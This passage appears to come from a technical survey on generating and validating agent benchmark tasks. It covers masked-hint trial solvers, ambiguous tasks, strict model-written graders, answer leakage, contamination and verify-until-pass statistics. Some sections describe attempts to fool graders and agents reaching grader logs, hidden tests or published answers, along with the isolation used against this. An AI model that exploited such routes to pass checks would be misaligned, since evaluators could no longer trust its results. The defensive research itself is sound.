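The TASTE solver receives part of the answer. It runs only after a draft passes the policy review and the code checks, which confirm that every argument has a value, the records exist and have the right format, and the reference calls run. The solver then talks to the simulated user and tries to reach the target state.

τ²-bench already included an agent that sees the full list of reference calls. Keren and colleagues considered this too easy, because the agent could copy the calls without paying attention to the user. Giving no hints was too hard, because a capable agent could fail a perfectly valid task. As a compromise, they shuffle the calls and hide some of the arguments. The reported setting hides 30% of each call's arguments, rounded up. A call with one to three arguments therefore loses one, and a call with four to six loses two. The solver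 has two attempts.

For Dana's flight change, the hint could look like this:

```
change_booking("R52", ????)
get_booking(????)
search_flights("Boston", "Chicago", ????)
```

The solver has to put the calls in a sensible order, learn the travel date from Dana and choose a flight. If the solver moves her to B, this is evidence that her instructions include the date and that the records, policy and grader are consistent with one another. Keren and colleagues found that nearly all the tasks their solver passed were valid, though it also failed some valid ones.

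The hint still reveals Dana's booking number. If her instructions omitted it, the solver could take it from the first line and succeed, and the pipeline would accept a task that no agent could complete without the hint. If that line hid the booking number instead, it would reveal flight B, because the 30% setting removes only one of the two arguments. The table shows the results for two faulty versions of the task. In one, Dana doesn't know her booking number. In the other, she gives no travel date, so flights B and D both fit, but the grader accepts only B.

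| Hint for the last step | Missing booking number | Missing travel date |
|---|---|---|
| `change_booking("R52", "B")` | Not detected | Not detected |
| `change_booking("R52", ????)` | Not detected | Detected if the solver picks D |
| `change_booking(????, "B")` | Detected | Not detected |
| `change_booking(????, ????)` | Detected | Detected if the solver picks D |

The second row assumes that the search hint hides the date, as it does above. If it hid the destination instead, the solver would see "12 May" and could rule out flight D without asking Dana. When the hint supplies a value, the solver's success doesn't show that the instruction supplies it too. Hiding more arguments makes the test more informative, but it also makes the solver more likely to fail a sound task through its own mistakes. An example in the TASTE paper hides both arguments of a call that issues a travel certificate.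 Hiding both would require a stricter setting than 30%.

The solver also learns from the tool names which actions the task requires and how many times to perform them. This helps most after TASTE has rewritten a task to be harder, because the rewritten version goes through the same solver. In one such task, a customer demands $150 for a delayed flight, while the reference solution grants a $50 certificate. An unaided agent has to decide whether to compensate her and by how much. The hint reveals that a certificate is due, and also reveals the amount if masking leaves it visible. A pass then shows that the solver can reach the target state, but is weak evidence that an agent could have justified $50 from the policy and the records.

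Gemini-3-Flash both wrote the base tasks and acted as the solver, so the writer and solver could share assumptions. If the writer left out a detail that the same model would guess, the solver might fill it in without detecting the omission. This is another reason to use different model families for the two roles.

*Good Benchmarks* instead recommends using hints to find out why agents keep failing a task. A reviewer can temporarily add the intended method to the instruction and run an agent again. If the agent passes, the grader accepts correct work done by that method, and the difficulty lay in choosing it. If the agent still fails, the reviewer should examine the grader more closely. A generation pipeline could also run its solver without hints first and add them only after a failure. Tasks solved without hints would need no further proof that their instructions suffice, while those solved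 only with hints would go to a reviewer with a list of the details the solver had needed.

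## Ambiguous tasks and graders that reject correct work

A reference solution follows one reading of the request, and the grader usually follows the same one. If the request permits a second reading, replaying the reference solution doesn't test whether the grader accepts work based on that reading. The ambiguity shows up only when an agent follows the second reading and the grader rejects its correct work.

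Suppose Dana's airline adds flight E on 12 May at 16:00, with available seats and a standard fare of $160. Dana can fly at any time that day and asks for the cheapest flight the fare rule allows. Flights B and E both qualify, but the reference solution moves booking R52 to B, and the grader accepts only B. The replay succeeds and an agent that does nothing fails, so the task meets all four of FACET's conditions. The corruption test from APIFlow-Bench doesn't catch the error either. If a program moves R52 to E in the final database and the grader rejects the result, the test counts the rejection as correct.

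A trial solver can also miss the fault. If it picks between B and E at random, it has a 75% chance of passing at least once in two attempts. The tie affects scores in the finished benchmark for reasons unrelated to skill. An agent that takes the first of several equal search results may pass every time, while one that prefers later departures always fails.

The author can fix an ambiguous task by changing the records, the request or the grader. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that watch for events over long periods, changed the records. One task asked for an alert if any message mentioned a failure in a site's payment processing. Some messages were about problems on the checkout page, which might or might not count, so the team replaced them. A training task in *Agent World Model in the Wild* changes the request. Two surge protectors have the same listed specifications, so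 the user asks for the one with a white body and a digital display, which the agent can identify only from the product photos. The grader can also accept every equally good outcome, as Rana and Ivanov's grader does when two suppliers cost the same.

### How often model-written graders reject correct work

*VerifierBench* measures how well models write graders from the instruction and the environment alone. For each of 222 tasks from six agent benchmarks, a model received what an agent would receive, plus a description of the grader's input and output, and wrote a grader. The model could test the grader on its own solutions, but it did not see the reference solution or the 4,993 hidden cases that the researchers later ran.

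Of these cases, 1,566 are correct: the 222 reference solutions, 840 copies with cosmetic changes such as different formatting, and 504 solutions that use another implementation or route. The other 3,427 are incorrect: 2,629 ordinary errors, such as unfinished work, and 798 attempts to fool the grader. Before the experiment, the team removed 45 tasks because their original graders or answer keys were faulty.

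The true positive rate (TPR) is the percentage of a task's correct solutions that the grader passes, averaged over all tasks. The true negative rate (TNR) is the percentage of incorrect solutions that it fails, averaged in the same way. The normalized score combines the two:

```
score = TPR + TNR − 100
```

A perfect grader scores 100, and one that always gives the same verdict scores 0. Crashes and missing graders count as errors. The lowest-ranked model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini, had a TPR of 21.1% and a TNR of 89.5%, for a score of 10.6. GPT-6-astra ranked first with 62.1.

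All 19 models were better at rejecting incorrect work than at accepting correct work. TPR ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, and TNR from 79.2% to 96.3%. The averages over the models show where the problem is worst:

| What the grader judges | Tasks | Correct solutions passed | Incorrect solutions failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Interactions and final states | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
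| Changes to code | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

Dana's task belongs in the second row, where every model's graders passed fewer than half of the correct solutions. A grader can look secure simply because it passes so few solutions of any kind. On these tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's graders passed none of the attempts to fool them, but they also passed only 23.0% of the correct solutions.

Most false rejections came from graders that failed every case of their task, correct or incorrect, rather than from difficulty with unusual solutions. In the records of nine models, such graders caused 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections. GPT-6-astra's graders passed 57% of the solutions that took another route and 69% of the reference solutions, so they also rejected many of the most straightforward answers. In a separate batch that GPT-6-astra wrote under four settings, 68 to 75 of the 222 graders rejected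 everything.

### Why the models' own tests missed the faults

A single unjustified condition can make a grader reject every correct solution. In a τ²-bench banking task, the agent has to submit a customer's card application and record a closure reason. To catch unrelated changes to the records, GPT-6-astra wrote a grader with a list of permitted tools, but the list omitted a read-only tool that looks up the customer's past disputes. All nine correct hidden solutions used that tool, so the grader rejected them all for containing an "unrelated or unsupported mutation".

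GPT-6-astra had tried to test this grader on a correct solution, but it had already used up its allowed runs in the environment, so the test returned a fail. It then submitted the grader and acknowledged that the testing was incomplete. Even a successful test wouldn't have exposed the fault, because the test solution didn't use the missing tool.

In the other kind of failure, the grader passes its tests, but the tests never trigger its faulty condition. A task from Django, a framework for building websites, asks for a fix to certain database queries. One of GPT-6-astra's graders rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`, although the task doesn't forbid such changes. The grader seemed to work because it passed a test solution that changed `query.py` instead and failed an incorrect one. But all four correct hidden solutions changed an ordinary source file named `__init__.py`, so the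 grader rejected them before running any code.

More tests of the same sort would not have revealed the mistake, because the grader would still pass another correct change to `query.py` and fail an incorrect change to an `__init__.py` file. In a different harness (the program that runs the model and its tools), GPT-6-astra wrote a grader for the same task that protected only the test files and checked how the code behaved. It passed all four correct solutions and failed all ten incorrect ones, so removing the unjustified rule does not necessarily let incorrect work through.

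*VerifierBench* traces 16 faulty graders to conditions like these. During the model's own tests, eight of the graders never passed a complete correct solution, and the other eight passed only solutions that met the unjustified condition. The researchers chose these cases to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each kind is.

More reasoning didn't solve the problem. In the common harness, GPT-6-astra's overall score was only 0.5 points higher at high effort than at low effort. On 30 of 32 τ²-bench tasks, the high-effort model used up its 20 environment runs before it first wrote the grader, which never happened at low effort.

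### What a reference solution changes

Most synthesis loops have a reference solution, but the models in *VerifierBench* did not have one. A loop that runs the grader on the reference result, as FACET does, would immediately expose a grader that rejects everything.

GPT-6-astra's separate batch gives a rough estimate of how many false rejections would remain without graders that reject everything. Those graders caused 515 to 551 of the 552 to 587 false rejections under each setting, which leaves 25 to 37, or about 2% of the 1,566 correct cases. This estimate is probably too low for a real pipeline, because a generator that repairs a grader until the reference passes may leave other unjustified conditions in place, and because more than half of the correct hidden cases differ from the reference only in appearance.

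A reference solution can also introduce a fault, because a model that sees it may treat its details as requirements. In Dana's task, the reference makes flight B look like the only correct choice. *VerifierBench* can't show how often this happens, since its models weren't given a reference solution.

Zhang and colleagues found the same strictness on Terminal-Bench with their system Veritas, which also writes graders without a reference solution. Its graders passed only 45% of the reference solutions. Veritas tests a new grader once and asks for a replacement if it crashes or passes work known to be wrong, such as the untouched initial state. This test can't catch a grader that is too strict, because Veritas has no solution known to be right. Terminal-Bench's official graders more often made the opposite mistake and passed wrong work.

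### Looking for a second correct answer

People can look for other readings of a task by answering it without seeing the reference answer. *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 374 tasks based on questions that people asked online. Many of the questions were open-ended, so annotators rewrote them to have one fixed answer. Two people then answered each task independently. If they disagreed, a third person checked whether the task was ambiguous and settled the answer.

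People can disagree about a task because one of them made a mistake, even if the task isn't ambiguous. In a separate test, people solved 69.25% of the tasks. If the two respondents were that accurate and their errors were independent, both would be right on about 48% of tasks, and the third person would see many disagreements caused by mistakes. Rewriting a question can also change what it tests, so Li and colleagues reconstruct a task if more than half of the skills and environments it requires no longer match the original.

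It takes less work to ask a model whether the answer is unique. *MTA-Agent* (2026), which generates questions for search agents, has GPT-5.1 check this along with four other criteria in a single prompt. But the prompt contains the reference answer, so the model has to think of an alternative to an answer that already looks right. A model shown only Dana's request and the flight table would have more reason to notice E.

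*QuarkMedSearch* (2026) has models answer its medical search questions instead. It keeps a question only if several independent runs of one model all reach the reference answer, and different models also check the question in parallel. The second check matters because runs of one model may all interpret a question the same way. Like APIFlow-Bench's trial solver, this filter can also discard sound questions because they are hard.

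The pattern of disagreement can help separate the two causes. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) trains a classifier to recognize ambiguous questions from a set of candidate answers, and to keep its verdict when a false answer is added. The contradictions caused by a false answer centre on that answer, while those in an ambiguous question are spread across the answers. A task verifier could look for a similar pattern. If four solvers choose B and four choose E, that suggests a tie, while seven choosing B and one choosing C suggests that one solver missed the fare rule.

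When a task uses a small database, code can often determine whether more than one answer fits the request. A query for standard-fare flights on 12 May with a free seat, sorted by price, would show B and E tied at the top. If the query captures everything in the request, this check takes less compute and is more thorough than a panel of solvers.

### Inspecting how solvers' attempts are graded

Many agent tasks have no short answer to compare, so a pipeline has to examine what the solvers did and whether the grader judged it correctly. *Agent World Model in the Wild* generates training tasks and has agents with varied models and harnesses make six attempts at each one, three of them with hints. Three judges then assess every attempt: the grading code, a model that reads the record, and an agent that inspects the environment. If any verdicts differ, the generator receives the evidence and revises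 the grading criteria and code.

In Dana's case, one solver would probably choose E, and the two model-based judges might object when the code rejected that answer. But if every solver took the first search result, all six would choose B and nobody would discover the tie. The judges could also share the author's reading, since GLM-5.2 both wrote the tasks and acted as the inspecting agent.

Some evidence suggests that this check improves the tasks. A small model trained on tasks produced without it averaged 22.56 over four benchmarks, compared with 31.86 for tasks produced with all the checks. Removing any of the other four checks lowered the score less. In another test, on 100 attempts, the grading code agreed with the majority of judges from three model families 95% of the time.

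### Testing the grader with valid variants

*VerifierBench* requires every set of test cases to expose three useless graders: one that passes everything, one that fails everything and one that passes only the reference solution. FACET's two grader runs would catch the first two. Catching the third requires valid variants, which are other solutions that satisfy the request.

For Dana's task, the agent could search for flights twice before changing the booking in one variant, and ask her to confirm the flight first in another. Both should pass. In a third, the agent could move her to E, and whoever labels that variant has to decide whether E is correct. The variants can therefore reveal an ambiguity in the request as well as a fault in the grader, but only if someone thinks to include a variant that exposes the problem.

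A reviewer can also start from the grader and trace each of its conditions to the instruction, the tool definitions or the rules of the environment. The reviewer then tests each condition with a change the task permits, which the grader should accept, and a change that breaks a requirement, which it should reject. Tracing would expose the Django rule against changing `__init__.py`, because nothing in the task supports it. It would also expose the condition in Dana's grader that requires flight B, since her request requires only the cheapest permitted flight. *VerifierBench* recommends tracing conditions but doesn't test whether it helps.

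Veritas gives indirect evidence that it would. Its instructions tell the model to judge required outcomes, leave open whatever the task leaves open, and make each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured how well its graders agreed with the official ones on 58 τ²-bench tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Removing these instructions lowered agreement from 0.787 to 0.250, because the model added more checks and rejected more correct work. A coding agent without Veritas's additions reached 0.563. The team had used these tasks while developing Veritas and ran each configuration once, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the instructions made little difference.

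The methods find different faults:

| Check | Catches | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model if the answer is unique | Obvious second answers | Answers the model doesn't think of |
| Independent solvers | Different readings that solvers actually choose | Readings that no solver tries |
| Valid variants | Graders that reject known correct alternatives | Alternatives nobody has written |
| Tracing each condition | Rules with no basis in the task | Requirements the grader doesn't check |

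Tracing conditions takes one careful reading and no runs, so a pipeline can do it for every task. The results can also help in choosing which variants to write, because each permitted choice that the grader restricts may lead to a false rejection.

### Ambiguity on purpose

Some benchmarks deliberately remove a necessary fact to test whether the agent notices and asks for it. *Ambig-DS* (2026) does this with data-science tasks. In tasks where the quantity to predict was ambiguous, five agents chose the wrong one 39% to 63% of the time and never mentioned the ambiguity. Human reviewers checked that every ambiguous version allowed plausible alternatives and that the choice between them mattered.

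These tasks still need one correct resolution, or the grader can't tell whether the agent found it. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) stores it outside the agent's environment. The benchmark's 300 programming and database tasks contain 1,131 gaps, or "blockers". About 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, one database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining quick.

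The agent can ask for the missing fact through a tool called `ask_human()`. A model compares the question with a list of registered blockers and returns the stored resolution if one matches. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". In a comparison with human labels, this model recognized 91% of the relevant questions, so an agent can occasionally ask a relevant question and get no help. Trinh and colleagues add more phrasings to the list when a task's recognition rate is too low.

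Every blocker must have a single, exact resolution that the agent can't infer from the available material or easily guess. Two tests then check the whole task. The reference models must pass no more than 5% of the time without the tool, which confirms that the agent needs the missing facts. At least one model must pass close to 90% of the time when given all of those facts, which confirms that they are enough.

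Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the facts, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for them. On the programming tasks, its rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. The benchmark also scores the questions, so that an agent can't succeed by asking about everything. Precision is the share of questions that address a blocker, recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about, and Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean. An agent that resolves four of five blockers with 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, for an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

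*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also keeps one intended result for each task, but agents get no answer to their questions. Each of the 48 tasks has a complete version and six others, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. The grader scores all seven versions against the complete one. In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file, while the ambiguous one asks for "a suitable summary". An agent that writes a sensible paragraph fails because the grader still checks for the line count.

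In an ordinary test of competence, that would be a false rejection, much like the failures on RUT-Bench's vague requests. Huang and colleagues use it to measure how missing information affects success. Across five models and four harnesses, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs on the complete tasks and 12.5% when the goal was missing. When a constraint was missing, they finished the work in 77.5% of runs but never succeeded, because every finished run broke the unstated rule. One such request encouraged the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful, although the grader counted opening it as a violation. The zero success rate is therefore weak evidence of how carefully the agents worked.

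To estimate how much asking questions could help, they replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from 0% to 3.2% for missing constraints, because agents rarely asked about restrictions they had no reason to suspect. The estimate is generous because it assumes that every question would get all the missing information.

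Dana's task could fairly test whether an agent asks about the tie if the user simulator's instructions included a preference for the 13:00 flight, to be revealed only on request. The grader could then rightly accept only B. But an agent that never asked would still pass half the time by guessing, far above HiL-Bench's 5% limit. The task would need 20 equally cheap flights to meet that limit.

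## Leaked answers and shortcuts

An ambiguous task can fail an agent that did everything right, while a leaking task can pass one that skipped the work.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) use the term "ground truth access" for cases where an agent has information it wasn't meant to have and so can pass without completing the intended task. They built model-based scanners that look for such flaws in records of agents' runs, and they rate each leak by its effect. A clear leak gets 2 out of 3 if it doesn't seem to affect the benchmark's validity, and 3 if it changes pass rates.

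The answer can reach the agent by four routes:

| Route | Example in Dana's task |
|---|---|
| The instruction names the tool, an identifier or the result | Dana asks for flight B. |
| The environment contains the solution or the grader's expected values | A file that the agent can open shows R52 on flight B at $160. |
| The verifier's feedback pushes solution details into the instruction | The verifier finds the request unclear, and the generator adds "flight B" to it. |
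| The public task enters later models' training data | A later model remembers that R52 moves to flight B. |

### Instructions and environments that contain the answer

An agent can see notes meant for a benchmark's authors. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026), which compares ways of reporting errors to agents, describes a field named `success_criteria` that the experimenters used as a reminder of what a correct result looked like. In one task it read "Agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream". The model saw this field in every condition, so it did well even with uninformative error messages, and the advantage of better messages looked smaller than it was. The paper warns that this can happen whenever the same author writes the task's descriptions and the code that checks the answer. In a synthesis pipeline, one generator often writes both.

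An instruction can also give away facts that the agent is supposed to ask for. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), agents interview a simulated customer before building an AI system to meet the customer's needs. For comparison, the researchers replaced the interview with a task description that listed every requirement. Scores rose in all four comparisons, by 6.8 to 19.8 points, although each setting had only three builds and the researchers didn't test whether chance could explain the differences. An instruction that listed the requirements by mistake would also spare the agent the work of asking for them.

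The grader can leak information into the agent's environment. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 77 command-line tasks with runs of up to three hours, and its grader scores the work every 30 minutes. Each time, the grader could leave logs or hidden test data where the agent would find them. The team therefore separated the grader from the agent's processes and cleared its logs before the agent resumed. They also checked successful runs for access to grader files and replaced affected results with clean runs. *AppSci-Bench* stops the agent's container before starting the environment that holds the evaluation records, because a program left running in the background could otherwise reach them.

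An agent with internet access can reach every published copy of the benchmark. *Glasseek* (2026), which covers the training and testing of search agents, describes five forms of this leakage, including retrieving the reference answers directly and finding records of earlier agents' solutions. Its harness filters search queries and results for the benchmark's name and known sources of leaks. Tasks built on published data have the same problem, so *SkillBuffBench* (2026) separates the outcomes from the input data before the run and keeps the outcome files out of the agent's environment.

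### How the loop can cause a leak

A generator and verifier can also create a leak in a task that started without one, as they did in the second round of Dana's task. Her request lacked only a travel date, but the generator had access to the reference solution and added the answer to the request. Adding the answer resolves any objection that a request lacks information, whichever fact is missing.

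| Dana's request | Work left for the agent |
|---|---|
| "Move R52 to a cheaper flight to Chicago." | It can't tell whether she wants flight B or flight D. |
| "Move R52 to a cheaper flight to Chicago on 12 May. Any time is fine." | It has to search, compare prices and apply the fare rule. |
| "Move R52 to the 13:00 flight on 12 May, the one for $160." | It only has to look up the flight number. |
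| "Move R52 to flight B." | It only has to make the change. |

The last version is also the most likely to pass the checks for other faults. The reference solution still runs, a trial solver succeeds more often, and nobody can read the request as asking for flight D. A loop that checks only for unsolvable and ambiguous tasks therefore rewards the generator for leaking the answer, and early stopping keeps the version that leaks it.

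The wording of the objection can lead the generator to leak the answer. If the objection is "the agent cannot tell that the answer is flight B", the generator may add the flight to the request. "The request gives no travel date" identifies the missing fact without giving the answer. Detailed feedback helps a model repair its work, but some of those details should stay out of the text that the agent reads.

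Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, guard against this in a pipeline that repeatedly extends command-line tasks to make harder ones for training. When a task fails validation, the model that repairs it sees the logs and the grader's results, but its prompt forbids copying grader failures, hidden expected values or exact assertions into the instruction. The model may expand the instruction only if the existing one is inconsistent or gives the agent nowhere to start. The model that first writes the instruction gets a filtered list of requirements instead of the grader's code. A program then rejects instructions that reveal private test paths, read like step-by-step directions, or exceed 180 words or 1.6 times the length of the original.

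In the last of the pipeline's 15 rounds, an audit found literal leakage in 0% of the instructions and references to private tests in 0.1%, so the rules seem to prevent direct copying. A paraphrased answer, such as the time and price of Dana's flight, probably wouldn't count as literal leakage.

### Searching for the answer

Code can search everything the agent sees for details that belong only in the solution. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, do this for ToolBench-X, a benchmark of tasks with unreliable tools. A tool may time out or return a value under an unexpected name, but the agent can always recover and reach the answer. The error messages and recovery hints could also reveal the answer.

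Their program searches the prompt, tool descriptions and metadata, error messages and hints for the reference answer. It also searches for variants of the answer with different capitalization, spacing, punctuation, units or number formats. Human reviewers then consider whether someone could infer the answer without running the tools. Of 1,250 candidate tasks, 54 failed the leakage check, and the team revised, regenerated or removed them. The other 1,196 passed, but some may still contain leaks that the check missed.

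Dana's request shows why a simple search is unreliable. A case-insensitive search for the letter B also matches the start of "booking", so the program has to look for whole words. It also has to allow R52, because the agent needs that identifier to find her record. The program would still miss "the 13:00 flight on 12 May, the one for $160", which identifies the flight without naming it.

Automated searches for leaks can produce many false alarms. *AppSci-Bench* searched the files, model calls and event logs of its seven tasks for signs of privileged material, using deliberately broad terms. People read all 348 hits and found no real leaks. The search had flagged the phrase "ground truth", which agents used for test cases they made up themselves.

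A narrower search produces a cleaner result but supports a narrower claim. Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, test whether a system can find the files a programming agent needs to read next. The benchmark has 427 samples, in which the query comes from real development records on GitHub, such as a review comment or a failed test. They report zero leaks in four "fatal" categories:

- the exact path of a file that the system should find;
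- the raw patch, meaning the code changes that resolved the problem;
- the identifier of the commit that contains the fix;
- automatically generated suggestions or review analyses.

Qin and Xie had already removed this material from the queries, so the zeros mainly confirm that the cleaning worked. They claim only that the benchmark excludes direct leaks of these four kinds, not that they labelled every useful file or that the queries contain no clues. Failure messages keep their visible file references, because a real programmer would see them too. In a classification of 287 samples, 96 fell mainly into a group whose queries contain cues to the target's path or symbols. Because no model wrote the queries, the result is only weak evidence of how often a generator leaks answers.

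### Reviewers and restricted solvers

A model can recognize a paraphrased answer that a text search would miss, but only if it is prompted to look for leaks. In Keren and colleagues' TASTE pipeline, the reviewer is prompted to judge whether a competent agent could complete the task, and to fail only tasks that are fundamentally broken. Dana's request for flight B would pass this review because it makes the task easier to complete.

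*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to compare each instruction with the grader and check that the agent has enough information to satisfy the grader but can't see the hidden answers. Checking both conditions is better for a repair loop than checking only for enough information, because a repair could pass that single check by adding the answer to the instruction. The paper gives no figures for how many tasks failed this review or how many leaks the review missed.

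The design of 30 of the tasks also reduces the risk of leaked answers. In these tasks, the agent has to write a program that reproduces the behaviour of existing scientific or engineering software. The agent sees six examples of inputs and outputs, and the grader uses three others, so the examples the agent sees can be detailed without containing the graded answers.

Another check is to remove something the agent should need and see whether it still succeeds. The do-nothing test is the extreme case. For Dana's task, a pipeline could remove `search_flights`. If a solver still moves her to flight B on every attempt, it must have learned the answer from somewhere else. This check would catch "Move R52 to flight B", but not the version that gives the time and price, because the solver would still need the search to find the flight number.

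Running the task without the policy would catch that version. Without the fare rule, a solver looking for the cheapest flight on 12 May should pick C at $120. If it always picks B, the request makes the rule unnecessary. A pipeline therefore has to remove each piece of evidence separately, which takes many more runs than a text search.

*ReplicationBench* (2025), which asks agents to reproduce results from astrophysics papers, removed the tools for running code and made models guess every answer. The models recalled fewer than 9% of the answers. The paper cautions that this is not a strict upper bound on contamination. A model might, for instance, remember enough about an astrophysics paper to choose the right analysis without remembering the final number.

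*No More, No Less* (2026) removed parts of the instruction instead. Claude Opus 4.7 could still solve six command-line tasks with 75% to 95% of the text removed, so the researchers dropped those tasks from their analysis. One shortened instruction was just "Fix the proof in plus_comm.v." The file itself may show what needs doing, or the model may know the task from training, so solving it doesn't necessarily mean the original instruction leaked the answer.

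### Too little information or too much

Removing a leak can make a task ambiguous. If the verifier flags "the 13:00 flight on 12 May, the one for $160" and the generator deletes the whole phrase, the task also loses the date, and flight D becomes a valid choice again. Restoring the whole phrase fixes the ambiguity but brings back the leak.

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, show both problems in one programming task. Their pipeline writes training tasks for a small coding model and revises them until the model solves about half of its attempts. The task concerns a function that finds the narrowest interval containing a given share of the data. The code, the reference solution and the tests stayed the same while the wording changed:

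| What the instruction contains | Length | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|
| The goal, but not whether endpoints count or how to measure width | 1,883 characters | 0% |
| The goal and both definitions, but not the location of the fault | 2,398 characters | 50% |
| The class, the method, a failing input and the error message | 403 characters | 100% |

The shortest version gives away the most, so limiting the length of an instruction doesn't prevent leaks. Whether an instruction leaks depends on the kind of detail it includes. The middle version adds detail about which results count as correct, while the shortest shows the model where to look. In Dana's case, "on 12 May" is a requirement and "flight B" is a solution. A verifier can flag the missing requirement without calling for more detail in general.

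The success rates depend on the solver, so they can't identify a leak by themselves. A stronger model might guess the missing definitions and solve the first version, or solve the second every time. *CalibForge* (2026), another pipeline for training tasks, also notes that pass and fail results don't show what is wrong with a task. Its records of solver runs revealed overly explicit instructions, underspecified requirements and overly strict graders.

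These examples show that both faults occur in generation loops, and that the same task can have either one depending on its wording. Kim and colleagues illustrate a single task and *CalibForge* describes selected cases, so the examples can't establish how often fixing one fault introduces the other. Measuring that would require a log of the faults in every version of a draft.

Some requirements can go in the environment instead of the instruction. Li, Shi and colleagues require the instruction to state any condition that affects the score and appears nowhere else. If a document in the workspace explains the condition, the instruction gives the agent a starting point for finding that document. The instruction doesn't need to mention checks that only reject placeholders or hard-coded answers. In an optional test with instructions at five levels of detail, they also drop from the grader any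 condition they drop from the instruction. By that rule, if Dana's request didn't mention the date, the grader would have to accept flight D.

Their audit suggests that a pipeline can write tasks with less missing information without adding direct leaks. The share of tasks at risk from overly short instructions fell from 41.6% in the first round to 7.5% in the last, while literal leakage remained negligible. But the audit measures alignment by counting how many stated requirements have a matching check. It doesn't count checks that match no stated requirement, which are the ones that would fail an agent unfairly.

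### Tasks that models have already seen

Even a sound task can leak after publication, because its instruction, its solution and records of successful runs can all enter the training data of later models. This problem is known as contamination. *TensorBench* (2026) grades programs by their behaviour, so an agent can't pass just by producing code that looks like a stored patch. A memorized patch that works will still pass, though, and the paper acknowledges that contamination remains a risk.

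*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes seeing the test items, or close copies of them, from seeing many examples of the same kind of task. A model that has practised on 10,000 similar maths questions may solve a new one by following a familiar pattern. Writing new tasks helps with memorized items but not necessarily with familiar patterns. If Dana's task gets new names, prices and flight numbers, a model can't reuse the answer "flight B", but it may still have learned from similar tasks that the cheapest flight usually has the wrong fare type.

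*EMemBench* (2026) generates its questions from each agent's own actions in a game, but acknowledges that models could still learn the question templates because its procedure is fixed. Changing the policy values too, as in τ^τ-Bench, makes memorized rules useless, but a model may still recognize the general form of the task.

Recent measurements don't show a large effect from memorized answers, but they are limited. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover findings from published papers, and compares papers from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. On hard tasks, agents did better on the newer papers, with the average score rising from 15.4 to 24.8 for o4-mini and from 22.6 to 31.0 for GPT-5. On easy tasks, o4-mini's score fell from 58.9 to 42.1, as one would expect from contamination, while GPT-5's stayed about the same. These groups are small because the full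 set has only 40 tasks. Neither this study nor ReplicationBench includes customer-service tasks, where an agent could benefit from knowing the policy without remembering any answer.

Developers of training data also check whether their tasks overlap with benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark instances, including the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. It searches for exact and near-exact matches and also judges whether the tasks mean the same thing.

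Li, Shi and colleagues compared samples of their training tasks with 235 tasks from three benchmarks and found no shared run of 13 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. This is good evidence that the task instructions weren't copied, but they also prompted the generator to write in the style of Terminal-Bench, one of the benchmarks they then used to test the trained models. A search for matching text can't measure how much familiarity with that style helps the models.

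None of these studies directly tests whether regenerating tasks fixes contamination. Researchers could test this by generating two sets of tasks with the same pipeline, publishing one and keeping the other private, then comparing later models' scores on both. A higher score on the public set would suggest that a model had memorized tasks. Familiarity with the pipeline's patterns would raise both scores, so detecting it would require a third set built by a different method.

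## What stopping at the first pass does when the verifier errs

When a loop stops as soon as the verifier passes a draft, the number of bad tasks that get into the benchmark depends on the quality of the drafts and on how often the verifier passes bad tasks and rejects good ones. If the loop repairs its drafts, the number also depends on how the repairs change them.

### Purity and yield with fresh drafts

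Let v be the share of drafts that are valid. The false acceptance rate f is the probability that the verifier passes an invalid draft, and the false rejection rate r is the probability that it fails a valid one. A single round of checking gives:

```
share of drafts accepted:  s = v(1 − r) + (1 − v)f
purity:                    v(1 − r) / s
```

Suppose half the drafts are valid and both error rates are 0.2. Out of 100 drafts, the verifier accepts 40 valid ones and 10 invalid ones, so the purity is 0.80. Purity also depends on the generator. If only 20% of the drafts were valid, the same verifier would accept 16 valid and 16 invalid ones, for a purity of 0.50.

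Now suppose the generator throws away each rejected draft and writes a new one from scratch, with the same independent chance of being valid. An accepted draft is then equally likely to be valid whether it is the first or the fifth, so more rounds change only the yield:

```
yield after n drafts = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ
```

In the example, the yield is 50% after one draft, 75% after two and 87.5% after three, while the purity stays at 80%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the equivalent result for models that sample answers until a verifier accepts one. The probability of submitting a correct answer is the purity multiplied by the yield, so it cannot exceed the purity, however many samples the model draws.

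Under these conditions, stopping early does no harm, because a second accepted draft would be no better on average than the first. In Iyengar's simulation on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted program succeeded about as often as spending the whole budget, and cost 5% to 25% less.

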